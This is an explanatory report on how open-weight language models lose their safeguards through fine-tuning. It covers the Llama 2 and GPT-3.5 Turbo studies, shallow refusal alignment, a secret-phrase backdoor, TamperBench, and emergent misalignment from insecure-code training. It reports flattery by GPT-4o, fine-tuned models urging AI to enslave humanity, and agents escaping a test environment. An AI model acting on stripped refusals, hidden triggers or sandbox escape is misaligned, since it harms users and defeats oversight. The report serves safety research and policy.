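# Harmful fine-tuning of open-weight AI models, and the misuse risk of small models that anyone can copy

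## How a benign model is retrained, shrunk and copied

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a finished AI model more dangerous, whether or not the person training it intends that. It removes the model's refusals, adds harmful abilities or makes its behaviour worse in general. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Developers release most of them as benign models, which are meant for ordinary use and trained to refuse harmful requests. An altered model is a copy that has lost those safeguards or gained harmful abilities after someone other than the developer changed it. Small models, defined here as language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, deserve particular attention because many run on computers that individuals can own.

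### Pretraining, safety training, fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and they are meaningless until training sets them.

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer runs the model over a huge amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token better. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, with 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters, that were each trained on trillions of tokens. The larger took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's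 H100 chips, and the smaller took a little over a tenth as many. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained to withhold any of it.

Training works by lowering a number called the loss. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective for fine-tuning as a sum to maximise, and the loss is the same sum with a minus sign:

$$L(\Phi) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

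$\Phi$ stands for all the weights, $\mathcal{Z}$ for the training data, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for its paired answer in the data. $P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the answer's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. In pretraining there is no separate prompt, and $y$ is the text itself. A correct token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The training program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the total loss, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats.

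Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two usual steps of training after the base model. Supervised fine-tuning applies a loss like the one above to a set of ideal responses, written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then has the model write its own responses, rates them, and shifts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The model learns to refuse if the ideal responses refuse to help with crimes and the ratings reward refusal.

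The formula does not depend on whether $y$ is a good answer. If a prompt asks for help with a fraud, the same code can raise the probability of a polite refusal or of a helpful plan, depending on which one the training data pair with the prompt. In reinforcement learning, whoever chooses the ratings likewise chooses which behavior is reinforced. Safety training is therefore one more round of adjustment to the weights, and a later round can reverse its effects.

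From here on, fine-tuning means that later round, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Most fine-tuning is harmless, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of contract law. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that customising a model typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and it expected the gap to widen. Someone who wants a harmful model does not need to repeat the 2.1 million chip-hours of training that OpenAI has already done.

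### Adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a new file as large as the original. Hu and colleagues developed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which instead produces a small file of extra weights called an adapter.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. LoRA leaves this matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains only a correction to it, which it builds from two thin matrices:

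$$W = W_0 + BA$$

With a rank of 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is a 4,096 by 4,096 correction with only 8 independent directions. The number of entries to train is the rank times the sum of the two dimensions, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. Here that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent of the number in the original matrix. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins.

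Hu and colleagues guessed that a small correction could be enough because adapting a model to a new task needs changes in only a few directions. Their tests supported this, with LoRA matching or beating full fine-tuning on several models, up to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Those tests used ordinary language tasks and models that are now old, so they do not by themselves establish how well LoRA works for harmful skills. LoRA reduced the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one set-up, it also shrank the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, roughly the size of a few photographs.

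An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, but a user who has that model can load, remove or swap adapters in moments. The user can also add $BA$ into $W_0$ permanently, and the merged model has as many weights as the original and runs at the same speed. Once one person has trained and shared an adapter, anyone with the original model can use it after a short download. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that collections of ready-made adapters are growing on public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai.

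### Open weights, quantisation, distillation

Bengio and colleagues distinguish open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code under a permissive licence. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight. The difference hardly matters for fine-tuning, which requires only the weights. A company can also take a middle course between open and closed, keeping the weights on its own servers but letting customers submit data for fine-tuning. The customer gets an adapted model, and the company can still inspect the data and shut the model off.

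Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, or 16 bits each. OpenAI stores most of the weights in its two gpt-oss models at an average of 4.25 bits, which is why the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Rounding the weights this much loses some precision.

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It requires only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so a closed model can also serve as a teacher. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation spreads frontier capabilities but does not advance them, because it requires a stronger model to begin with.

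### Three effects of harmful fine-tuning

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, distinguish fine-tuning that removes safeguards from fine-tuning that adds harmful capabilities. Fine-tuning can also change a model's general behaviour, and each of these three effects requires different evidence.

Removing a model's refusals leaves its knowledge roughly unchanged. The altered model answers requests that the original refused, but its pretraining still limits how good those answers are. Researchers measure the change by counting how many harmful requests a model complies with. A high count does not show that the answers would help anyone, because they may be wrong.

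Adding a dangerous ability goes further, because the model learns to do something it could not do before. OpenAI tried this with its own open model, training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and described the work in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. The right way to measure the change is to test the model's skill or knowledge before and after training. An attacker also needs suitable training material, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

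The last effect is a change in the model's general behaviour, including on subjects absent from the training data. The most striking form is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data produces broadly harmful behaviour. A milder change of this kind appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, none of which OpenAI had intended. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. To detect such a shift, a tester has to think to ask about subjects unrelated to the training data.

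One round of fine-tuning can produce more than one of these effects, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### What a developer loses on publishing weights

Casper and colleagues use OpenAI's response to a faulty GPT-4o update as one half of a comparison. OpenAI completed the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the company could replace the faulty model for all of them because it controlled every copy.

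The other release in the comparison is gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at over 3 million a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn this release in the same way. It acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or optimise them directly for harm, and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access after release.

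Casper and colleagues' account comes down to four losses.

- **Monitoring.** A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are and look for signs of misuse. It sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines.
- **Moderation.** Companies often surround a model with filters that block harmful questions and answers, and they suspend accounts that break the rules. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but a user can simply leave them out.
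- **Correction.** The developer of an open model can publish a repaired version. It cannot make anyone install it.
- **Recall.** Existing copies keep working, and their owners can pass them on.

A developer can partly recall a released model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, points out in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that halting downloads still slows a model's spread. Bengio and colleagues agree that removing a model from the big hosting sites is a real barrier for casual users, though not for motivated ones who find a copy elsewhere. Some developers give up even this limited control. NTIA cites the French company Mistral, which released a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point at which to stop distribution.

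Control over closed models is imperfect too. Users trick them into giving forbidden answers, and OpenAI's checks before launch generally looked good but missed the trouble with GPT-4o. That failure makes the power to correct and recall a model look more valuable, if anything, because it suggests some faults only show up in use. Open models will have such faults too.

Whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model controls it and takes on much of the practical responsibility for it. Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia made this point to businesses in a joint paper, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They wrote that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" and warned that somebody may have modified a model before a business obtains it. They also warned that fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections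 without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. A buyer who tests only those tasks would not notice the change. The companies advise checking a cryptographic signature, which shows whether the file is the one the developer published. Legal responsibility for harm is harder to assign when a chain of people, often in different countries, modify a model and pass it on.

### The case for open weights

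The same lack of central control also produces the benefits of open-weight models. NTIA gives privacy as an example, since a hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its records to anyone. Running a model this way also prevents the developer from seeing how it is used, whether by a hospital or a criminal.

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues stress that open weights let people without that much money adapt these models, for instance to minority languages that large companies neglect or to medical note-taking. Open weights also let more people look for flaws. Casper and colleagues, who write about the risks, credit the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Much research on harmful fine-tuning also depends on access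 to model weights.

Companies also use open-weight models to save money and to have a choice of supplier. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90 per cent after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. The same article reports that when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used open models in its defence because, according to an executive at another firm, it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones.

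*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, an opinion piece from the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous than closed ones and that restricting them is currently the greater risk, to innovation and to liberty. The piece is right that openness alone does not make a model dangerous, since a weak model with published weights is still weak. It is less persuasive when the open and closed models are equally powerful, because the four losses then apply in full.

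Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and sources already make possible. If an altered model only repeats what a library or last year's open model would supply, its marginal risk is low, however alarming its answers look. NTIA adopted this standard in 2024 so that open models would not face stricter rules than equally risky alternatives. But Bengio and colleagues point out that even if each release adds only a little risk, the total can become large. The baseline also keeps rising, since the best open models are, by their estimate, less than a year behind the best closed ones.

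## Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo: a few harmful examples undo refusals

In 2023, fine-tuning a leading chatbot became cheap and common. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 models and encouraged developers to customise them. OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, by sending data to its servers. Both companies had put a great deal of work into safety training, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that very little of it survived a customer's own fine-tuning. Training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most of the harmful requests in their test.

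### Three kinds of training data

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They could change Llama 2's weights directly, but OpenAI ran the training for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they controlled only the data and the number of passes through it. They assumed an attacker who chooses the examples and otherwise follows the standard procedure.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on three kinds of data. The first was a set of 10, 50 or 100 openly harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. The second had only ten examples and nothing toxic, but it gave the assistant a new identity that puts obedience to the user first. The third was ordinary data that many developers use to make models more helpful. It included Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, a similar collection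 for models that also take in images.

To score the results, the researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibit, such as malware, fraud and political campaigning. They made sure that these did not overlap with the openly harmful training examples. GPT-4 was given the rules and a rating guide with each request and answer, and scored the answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers scored 5. To check GPT-4's ratings, the researchers compared them with human ratings.

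| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 new-identity examples (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

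The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own standing instructions for the model. Those instructions stayed the same within each row, so comparing the rates before and after fine-tuning is fair.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the ten harmful examples took five updates of the weights. Using 50 examples instead of ten raised its harmfulness rate to about 80 per cent, and using 100 did not raise it further. The altered models also complied with many kinds of request that the ten examples did not cover, so they had learned to stop refusing more generally.

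The new-identity result is a problem for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service and rely on inspecting the data, because neither GPT-4, used as a judge, nor OpenAI's moderation tool flagged any of the new-identity examples. GPT-4 did flag all 100 openly harmful examples, which OpenAI's own checks had let through, so better inspection of those was clearly possible. The new identity had little effect when the original models received it only as an instruction, and they often refused, but it worked after they were fine-tuned on it.

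Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened refusals less than fine-tuning on harmful examples, but it did so even when users intended no harm. Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and with every ordinary dataset. The researchers suspected gaps in the original safety training but could not rule out the pretraining data as a cause.

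In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2 per cent on the normal test, close to the original model's, and 63.3 per cent when the phrase was added. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a downloaded model is safe if someone else has altered it.

The same researchers later summarised the work for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), which argued that getting round the safeguards was just as easy and affordable for closed models as for open ones. That is true of the 2023 attacks, but it leaves out how each developer could respond. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publication, and OpenAI could tighten its checks for every later customer. Meta could not do the same for copies of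 Llama 2 already on other people's machines.

### Why so little data is enough

Ten examples are too few to teach a model how to carry out 330 different harmful requests, so Llama 2 must have learned any information it gave about them in pretraining. Fine-tuning only had to change whether the model would start to answer, which depends heavily on the first few tokens of the response.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from. On the same 330 requests, Llama 2 chat opened with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology 96.1 per cent of the time. Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, used a single stock phrase 96.7 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal to continue from.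 With the most effective opening, the harmfulness rate fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for base Llama 2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for base Gemma. In ordinary writing, a text that begins by declining to help usually goes on declining, and a base model has learned that pattern. Safety training can therefore prevent most harmful responses by making the model likely to open with a refusal.

To see whether it had done so, the researchers measured how far the two versions of a model disagree at each position $t$ of a harmful answer:

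$$D_t = \sum_{v} P_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the harmful answer so far, and $v$ runs over every token that could come next. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both versions give every token the same probability. It was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

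A little arithmetic shows how this can look like safety. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of everything after that:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose a base model gives the first token of a compliant answer to a harmful request a probability of 0.5, and safety training cuts that to 0.001. The answer becomes 500 times less likely, even though the probability of the rest of it, given that first token, has not changed. If later training raises the first token's probability back to 0.5, the harmful answer becomes as likely as it was before safety training. The experiments fit this explanation. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 chat produced harmful content for 42.1 per cent of requests, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so for 57.0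 per cent.

The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse beyond the opening words of an answer. People who write ideal responses for training do not write ones that begin to help with a crime and then stop. Reinforcement learning rates the answers the model itself produces, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so the ratings cannot penalise what it would have written there.

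A safety-trained model gives compliant openings a very low probability, so the first tokens of the harmful examples produce the largest losses. Fine-tuning therefore makes its largest adjustments at those tokens, which are also where the safeguard operates. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

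The best support for this account comes from an experiment that interfered with the mechanism. The researchers changed the training objective so that it held the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, with only a weak hold on the rest. The same 100 harmful examples now produced a rate of 4.6 per cent instead of 88.9 per cent. When they applied the weak hold to every token, the rate was 86.2 per cent. So protecting the opening made nearly all the difference. (As a defence it suits only a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, because someone with a downloaded model can choose another objective.)

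In another experiment, they trained Llama 2 to return to refusing even after a harmful beginning. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, this training cut the rate of harmful answers from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent. But fine-tuning the newly trained model on 100 harmful examples still brought the rate to 55.2 per cent. Shallowness explains why refusals disappear so quickly, but fine-tuning can undo deeper refusals too.

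According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the word *shallow* fits a model's output better than its internal computation. Partway through a harmful answer, the researchers inserted a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and examined the model's internal state there. The signs that the model had detected the harm grew clearer as the answer went on, even though the model kept writing. Shallowness also depends on how developers train the model. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of safety training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, on average over three models. That should help against supplied openings, but the 55.2 per cent result suggests that it won't necessarily help against retraining.

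### How ordinary data weakens refusals

It is harder to explain why fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset that wasn't built to cause harm, should make a model more willing to help with fraud. In 2023 the researchers suggested that the model might forget some of its safety training as it learns new material, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with training for harmlessness.

In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with a cheerful phrase agreeing to help, but many task datasets start directly with the answer. The model assigns such high probability to the phrase that its absence produces a large loss, so the first updates greatly change the model's predictions for the opening tokens. Refusals also depend on those tokens, so the updates affect them too.

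The researchers trained Llama 2 chat separately on a dataset for summarising conversations and another for turning questions into database queries. Most of the increase in harmfulness came in the first ten updates, when the rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.1 per cent with the summarising dataset and 13.6 per cent with the query dataset. More than 600 updates later, the rates were 25.5 and 14.9 per cent.

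The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis, but one of their side experiments makes it more convincing. When they repeated the training with the first ten updates smaller than usual, the final rate was 3.8 per cent instead of 23.4 per cent for summarising, and 3.3 per cent instead of 15.4 per cent for database queries. The model learned both tasks just as well. Accidental loss of refusals therefore seems to come partly from careless training, which a well-meaning developer can avoid. Smaller early updates did not prevent deliberate removal, since the rate still reached 89.4 per cent when the model was trained on the openly harmful examples.

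The loss also varies with the task and perhaps with the model. Training on school mathematics problems raised Llama 2's rate only from 1.5 to 3.3 per cent. Gemma's rate barely changed on any of the three tasks and never went above 2.9 per cent. The comparison cannot show whether this was due to Gemma's safety training or to how it was fine-tuned, because the researchers scaled Gemma's updates to a quarter of the size, which by their own explanation should do less damage.

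### TamperBench: 21 models, nine alterations

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are now old, and developers have had three years to respond. The broadest check on whether anything has changed is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security research group. The team altered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Some were base models and others had been trained further for chat. Five were versions of one Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

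The nine alterations fall into a few classes:

- **Ordinary fine-tuning** on harmless book text, once by changing all the weights and once with an adapter.
- **Openly harmful fine-tuning**, again in both forms, and a further version with the harmful data translated into French.
- **Jailbreak-tuning**, in three variants, which trains the model on harmful requests and answers that share a recurring framing.
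- **Interference with the model's internal representation of a request** while it runs, which leaves the weights as they were.

Earlier studies often tried only one training set-up, so a model could seem robust because the attack was poorly configured. Hossain and colleagues instead ran 40 attempts with varied settings for each model and each kind of fine-tuning, then picked the most harmful result in which the model had kept its general ability.

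They scored harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automated judge that marks each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was. They measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, and excluded any altered model that lost more than 10 per cent of its original score. Without this limit, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B was one that complied freely but whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent, so it would probably be of little use to most criminals.

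All 21 models failed, each with a worst score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Most of the built-in defences made little difference, and the one that clearly lowered the worst score had made its model much less capable before any attack.

The choice of method made little difference. The most effective method, a variant of jailbreak-tuning, averaged 0.84 across the models. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it used an adapter, which takes less compute.

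Ordinary fine-tuning again weakened refusals. For the undefended Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 after the two ordinary alterations and 0.85 after the malicious ones. The 0.35 overstates the everyday risk because the search here too picked the most harmful of 40 attempts, whereas a developer adapting a model to a new task would not be trying to find the most harmful version.

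### Differences between models

Within the Qwen3 family, chat models were generally less harmful than their base versions after malicious alteration. The 4-billion-parameter chat model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version. The chat model refused somewhat more often and gave slightly poorer answers when it complied. Among Llama models, the pattern was reversed. The altered 8-billion-parameter chat and base versions refused equally often, but the chat version's harmful answers were slightly more specific and convincing. It had lost its refusals but kept its ability to follow instructions well. Mistral's chat model already scored 0.64 before alteration and scored 0.90 afterwards.

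The smallest models' apparent resistance reflected a lack of ability rather than better safeguards. Qwen3's base model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the one with 8 billion. The two refused at nearly the same rate, but the smaller one wrote worse answers. Its limited ability is some comfort today, but that comfort will not last if small models keep improving.

Larger models don't resist harmful fine-tuning better either. In a smaller set of trials, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.86 after harmful fine-tuning with an adapter, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93. Both scores were higher than those of their 8-billion-parameter relatives under the same kind of attack.

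The absolute scores depend on the judge, so the second decimal place deserves little weight. When the team replaced its main judge with a smaller model trained to imitate it, the average for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model under malicious alteration dropped from 0.85 to 0.76. The patterns within the Qwen3 and Llama families held under both judges.

### Willingness and ability

A score of 0.90 does not by itself show that the model is now dangerous, because a model that stops refusing has gained no knowledge. Stanford HAI notes in its account of the 2023 experiment that the models complied with requests for specific tasks the researchers had never trained them on, which suggests that fine-tuning had uncovered behaviour that was already there.

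The scoring methods do not establish whether harmful answers are correct. Qi and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had judged whether answers were inappropriate, but had not measured how realistic, practical or potentially harmful they were. StrongREJECT also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, but a specific, convincing recipe can still be wrong. The condition on MMLU-Pro guarantees only that an altered model is about as capable as it was before. The altered model keeps the original's mistakes as well as its knowledge, and the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model got about 45 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions right.

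How much harm results from removing a model's refusals depends on the type of misuse. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a statement on the TamperBench results, warns of mass disinformation, sophisticated email scams and step-by-step instructions for making hazardous chemicals. Small models already write the fluent, plausible prose that a scam email needs, so refusal was the main barrier, and without it a user can produce such emails by the thousand. One wrong step can ruin an attempt to make a dangerous chemical, so a model that complies but lacks the necessary knowledge may be worse than useless. The same StrongREJECT score would therefore indicate quite different levels of risk in the two cases.

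Meta published the base version of Llama 2 as well as the chat version, and the base version gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the test requests with no fine-tuning. Because people could already use that version, stripping the chat version's refusals added less risk than one might infer from the jump from 0.3 to 80 per cent. It still added some, because base models are clumsy to use. When Hossain and colleagues read ten responses from the smallest Llama 3 base model, nine merely continued the user's text without replying to it. After harmful fine-tuning with an adapter, which taught the model no chemistry, eight out of ten contained a reply.

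Testing for dangerous knowledge is more direct than testing for refusals. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned 11 open-weight models for 500 updates on data meant to bring out hazardous biology knowledge, and tested them every 100 updates. Their score multiplies a model's error rate on hazardous biology questions by its accuracy on general questions and accumulates the product over the run, so a high score means the model stayed ignorant of the hazardous material while still answering general questions well. They found no clear relation between score and model size. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.334, above both the 0.6-billion version (0.277) and the 4-billion version (0.284).

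That ranking is uncertain because each test had only 100 questions. The standard error is about 5 percentage points for an accuracy near one half, and many of the gaps between models are small. A model can also score well either because it never knew much biology or because it resisted the attempt to teach it. The difference may not matter to someone worried about what a stranger could do with the model next week, since a model that lacks the knowledge is less dangerous whatever the reason, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well a safeguard holds.

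Lost refusals still matter. The models altered in 2023 kept their general abilities and even did slightly better on some tasks, and TamperBench found a highly compliant version of every model that had lost little or no ability. Removing refusals therefore gives the user nearly everything the model can do, though for Llama 2 that was not very much. The same cheap alteration works on far more capable models, so the refusal rate a developer reports at release applies only to unaltered copies. Anyone judging an open-weight release needs to know what the model can do without refusals and how much further training could add to that.

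## Insecure code: narrow bad data changes behaviour broadly

A model that has lost its refusals mostly does harm when somebody asks it to, but fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, it gave violent or sinister answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026.

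Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended the experiment at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They describe the original training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability. According to *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese summary from the journal's publisher, Nature Asia, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original model rarely did. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, and the original gave none. When the researchers asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model replied that AI should enslave humanity. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

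The test questions are open-ended. One asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, and in another the user just says they are bored. Eight of them became the standard test. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scoring, in which another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish does not count. Betley and colleagues chose questions that might bring out bad behaviour, so the 20 per cent figure probably overstates how often someone asking about a recipe would get a harmful reply.

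### What the two controls rule out

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two comparisons from the original study. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on secure code, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Fine-tuning alone, even on code, is therefore not enough to cause it. This check was necessary because even harmless data can weaken refusals, as the Llama 2 experiments showed.

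The other comparison kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user said the flawed code was for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. This model did not become broadly misaligned either, so the flawed code cannot be a sufficient cause. The remaining difference is what the answer implies about the assistant, which is helping if it supplies flawed code for a class but committing sabotage if it slips that code into a stranger's program.

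Giordani looked for this difference in the training process. For each example in the two datasets, he calculated the direction in which it would move part of the model's weights. Examples from the same dataset tended to push in similar directions, and those from different datasets in unrelated or opposing ones. So the model processes the same code differently depending on the request. The opposition is weaker evidence than it looks, because Giordani subtracted an average from the directions before comparing them. If two groups of equal size differ at all, subtracting their common average makes their own averages point in exactly opposite directions.

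The secure-code control also gives a less clear comparison in some newer models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four large models on Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure code. They scored the models' answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
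|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code did far more damage than training on secure code in every case. But the two Qwen models also lost 11 and 5 points after training on secure code, so part of their decline came from something other than the insecure code.

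### Other bad data and smaller models

Insecure code is a fairly weak way to cause the effect. Edward Turner and colleagues looked for simpler and stronger cases in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), they extended the finding to training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

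Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, such a model is about one gigabyte. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of its answers stayed coherent. That model is well within this report's definition of small, yet it did worse on the standard scoring than GPT-4o had with insecure code. Turner's team also produced the effect with the smallest possible kind of adapter, which adjusts one weight matrix in a single direction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means training only 8,192 numbers.

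Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, GPT-4o itself wrote 6,000 questions and three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. Both kinds of wrong answer caused misalignment in every subject, to a similar degree and more strongly than insecure code did, while the correct answers did not. For instance, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly.

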